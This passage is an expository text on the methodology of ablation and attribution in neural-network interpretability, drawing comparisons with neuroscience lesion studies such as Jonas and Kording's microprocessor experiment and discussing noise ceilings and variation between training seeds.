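Animal experiments need controls for the manipulation itself. Otchy and colleagues alternated muscimol with salt solution on different days and tested the rats for only ten minutes after each muscimol injection, to keep them from learning to work around the deficit. Quintana and colleagues removed a touch area from a separate group of mice to measure the effect of surgery. An artificial network needs none of these controls, because the intact and ablated versions can process the same prompt with everything else identical, and removing the hook restores the original exactly.

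For the same reason, testing more copies of a model adds no evidence. Recordings from five rats can support a cautious claim about rats, but testing five copies of GPT-2 small amounts to measuring one subject five times. A claim about language models in general requires testing different models. Even GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which are about the same size, gave quite different results for the same edit.

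Researchers can get new subjects by training the same architecture with new seeds, but they can't average ablation effects across these models head by head. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in another. Seeds work as repeats in data attribution because each training image is the same in every run. To use them as repeats for heads, researchers first have to match heads between models, and matching errors would look like noise.

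The last difference is that an attribution method runs on the same network that supplies the reference measurements. A neuron's random firing can't affect a vision model's predictions unless someone fits and tests the model on the same trials. But gradients and ablation effects computed from the same prompts share their random draws by default, which can inflate the method's score.

The method is also meant to replace the ablations, so it is natural to compare it with repeating them. With 100 prompts, the eight minor heads in the example have a reliability of 0.64, so ablations repeated on 100 new prompts would correlate at about 0.64 with the first set. An attribution method that scores 0.70 on separate prompts therefore estimates the true effects better than ablating on another 100 prompts would.

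### The microprocessor experiment

An ablation can explain little even when it is noise-free and has no overlooked side effects. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the results could be checked against its known workings. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its switching transistors and treated three games as the chip's behaviours, as if it were an animal.

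The lesion study forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Result of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

By the usual logic, some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that a given game may or may not need before its first frame. Testing other games would probably change the list.

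Other methods did little better. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined controls brightness directly. Granger causality, which infers influence from timing, correctly found that the registers (which hold small amounts of data) affect the accumulator (which holds results). But in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that summarises the activity of all transistors found the chip's clock signal but did not show how the chip computes.

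The simulated chip is deterministic, so the lesion results have a reliability of 1. An attribution method that predicted every result would get a perfect score and still identify the 186 transistors as specialists. More repeats wouldn't change this. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling exactly which code the chip runs, so that a lesion affects one computation at a time. For language models, this supports Huang's use of addition as a second task to check whether the copying heads were specialists.

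The 2016 Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports mixed reactions to the study, which had appeared online as a manuscript. Anthony Zador agreed that current methods might never show how the brain computes, and Christof Koch liked the study's "message of humility". Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains respond differently in different situations, have backup circuits, and rewire themselves as they learn, while a chip does the same thing every time. He also pointed out that a chip's software is separate from its hardware.

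The study also became known for a stronger claim than it made. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post, notes that The Economist's cover called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty". Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain than on a chip.

Sejnowski's objections apply only partly to language models. A frozen network is as repeatable as the chip and doesn't rewire itself between prompts. But it has backup components, and its program is stored in its connections, as in a brain. Its designers also didn't choose its mechanisms, so there is no known design to check an explanation against. Lesions may be more informative in a network than in the chip if training produces specialised parts, but the chip study is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

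### Is variation between seeds noise or unmeasured signal?

The most serious objection to noise ceilings in neuroscience is that some of the variation between trials is not noise. An animal may respond differently because it is more alert or has just moved, and a researcher who recorded these states could predict part of the difference. Write one response as

y = f(s) + g(z) + e,

where s is the stimulus, z the animal's internal state and e the remaining noise. If their variances are 1, 1 and 2, a model that knows only the stimulus can explain at most a quarter of the variance in single trials. A model that also knows the state can explain half. Both ceilings are correct, but for different kinds of model. Calling the lower one the limit for any model would be a mistake.

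The objection fully applies to prompts in a frozen network, where e is zero because everything that looks like noise is a function of the prompt.

When a model samples text, the random draws come from a number generator, so nothing inside the model predicts them in advance. But the sampled words are visible once written, and a single step can almost determine the answer, as in the geometry problem that Du and colleagues studied. A method that uses the text up to that step can predict much of what would seem random from the question alone.

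The case of retraining seeds is less clear. Researchers can record the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so some of the variation between seeds could be predictable. For instance, examples seen late in training may have more influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues already use this kind of information when they differentiate through individual training runs.

Two experiments would show how much of the variation is predictable. The first would combine ten sets of starting weights with ten orderings of the data and train all 100 models on the same subset. If models that share an ordering resemble each other, the ordering explains part of the variation. The second would train two models from the same seed, with a single starting weight changed very slightly in one of them. If the two differ as much as models with different seeds, the outcome depends on details too small to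 track, and treating the variation as noise is reasonable in practice.

Neither result would change the correction for a claim about the average model, because the variation between seeds averages out whether or not it is predictable. Predictability does matter for a claim about one deployed model. At a noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43, the seed accounts for about 77% of the variance in single models' outputs. A method that perfectly predicts the average model would leave that 77% unexplained, but dividing its score by the ceiling would give it a score of 1.
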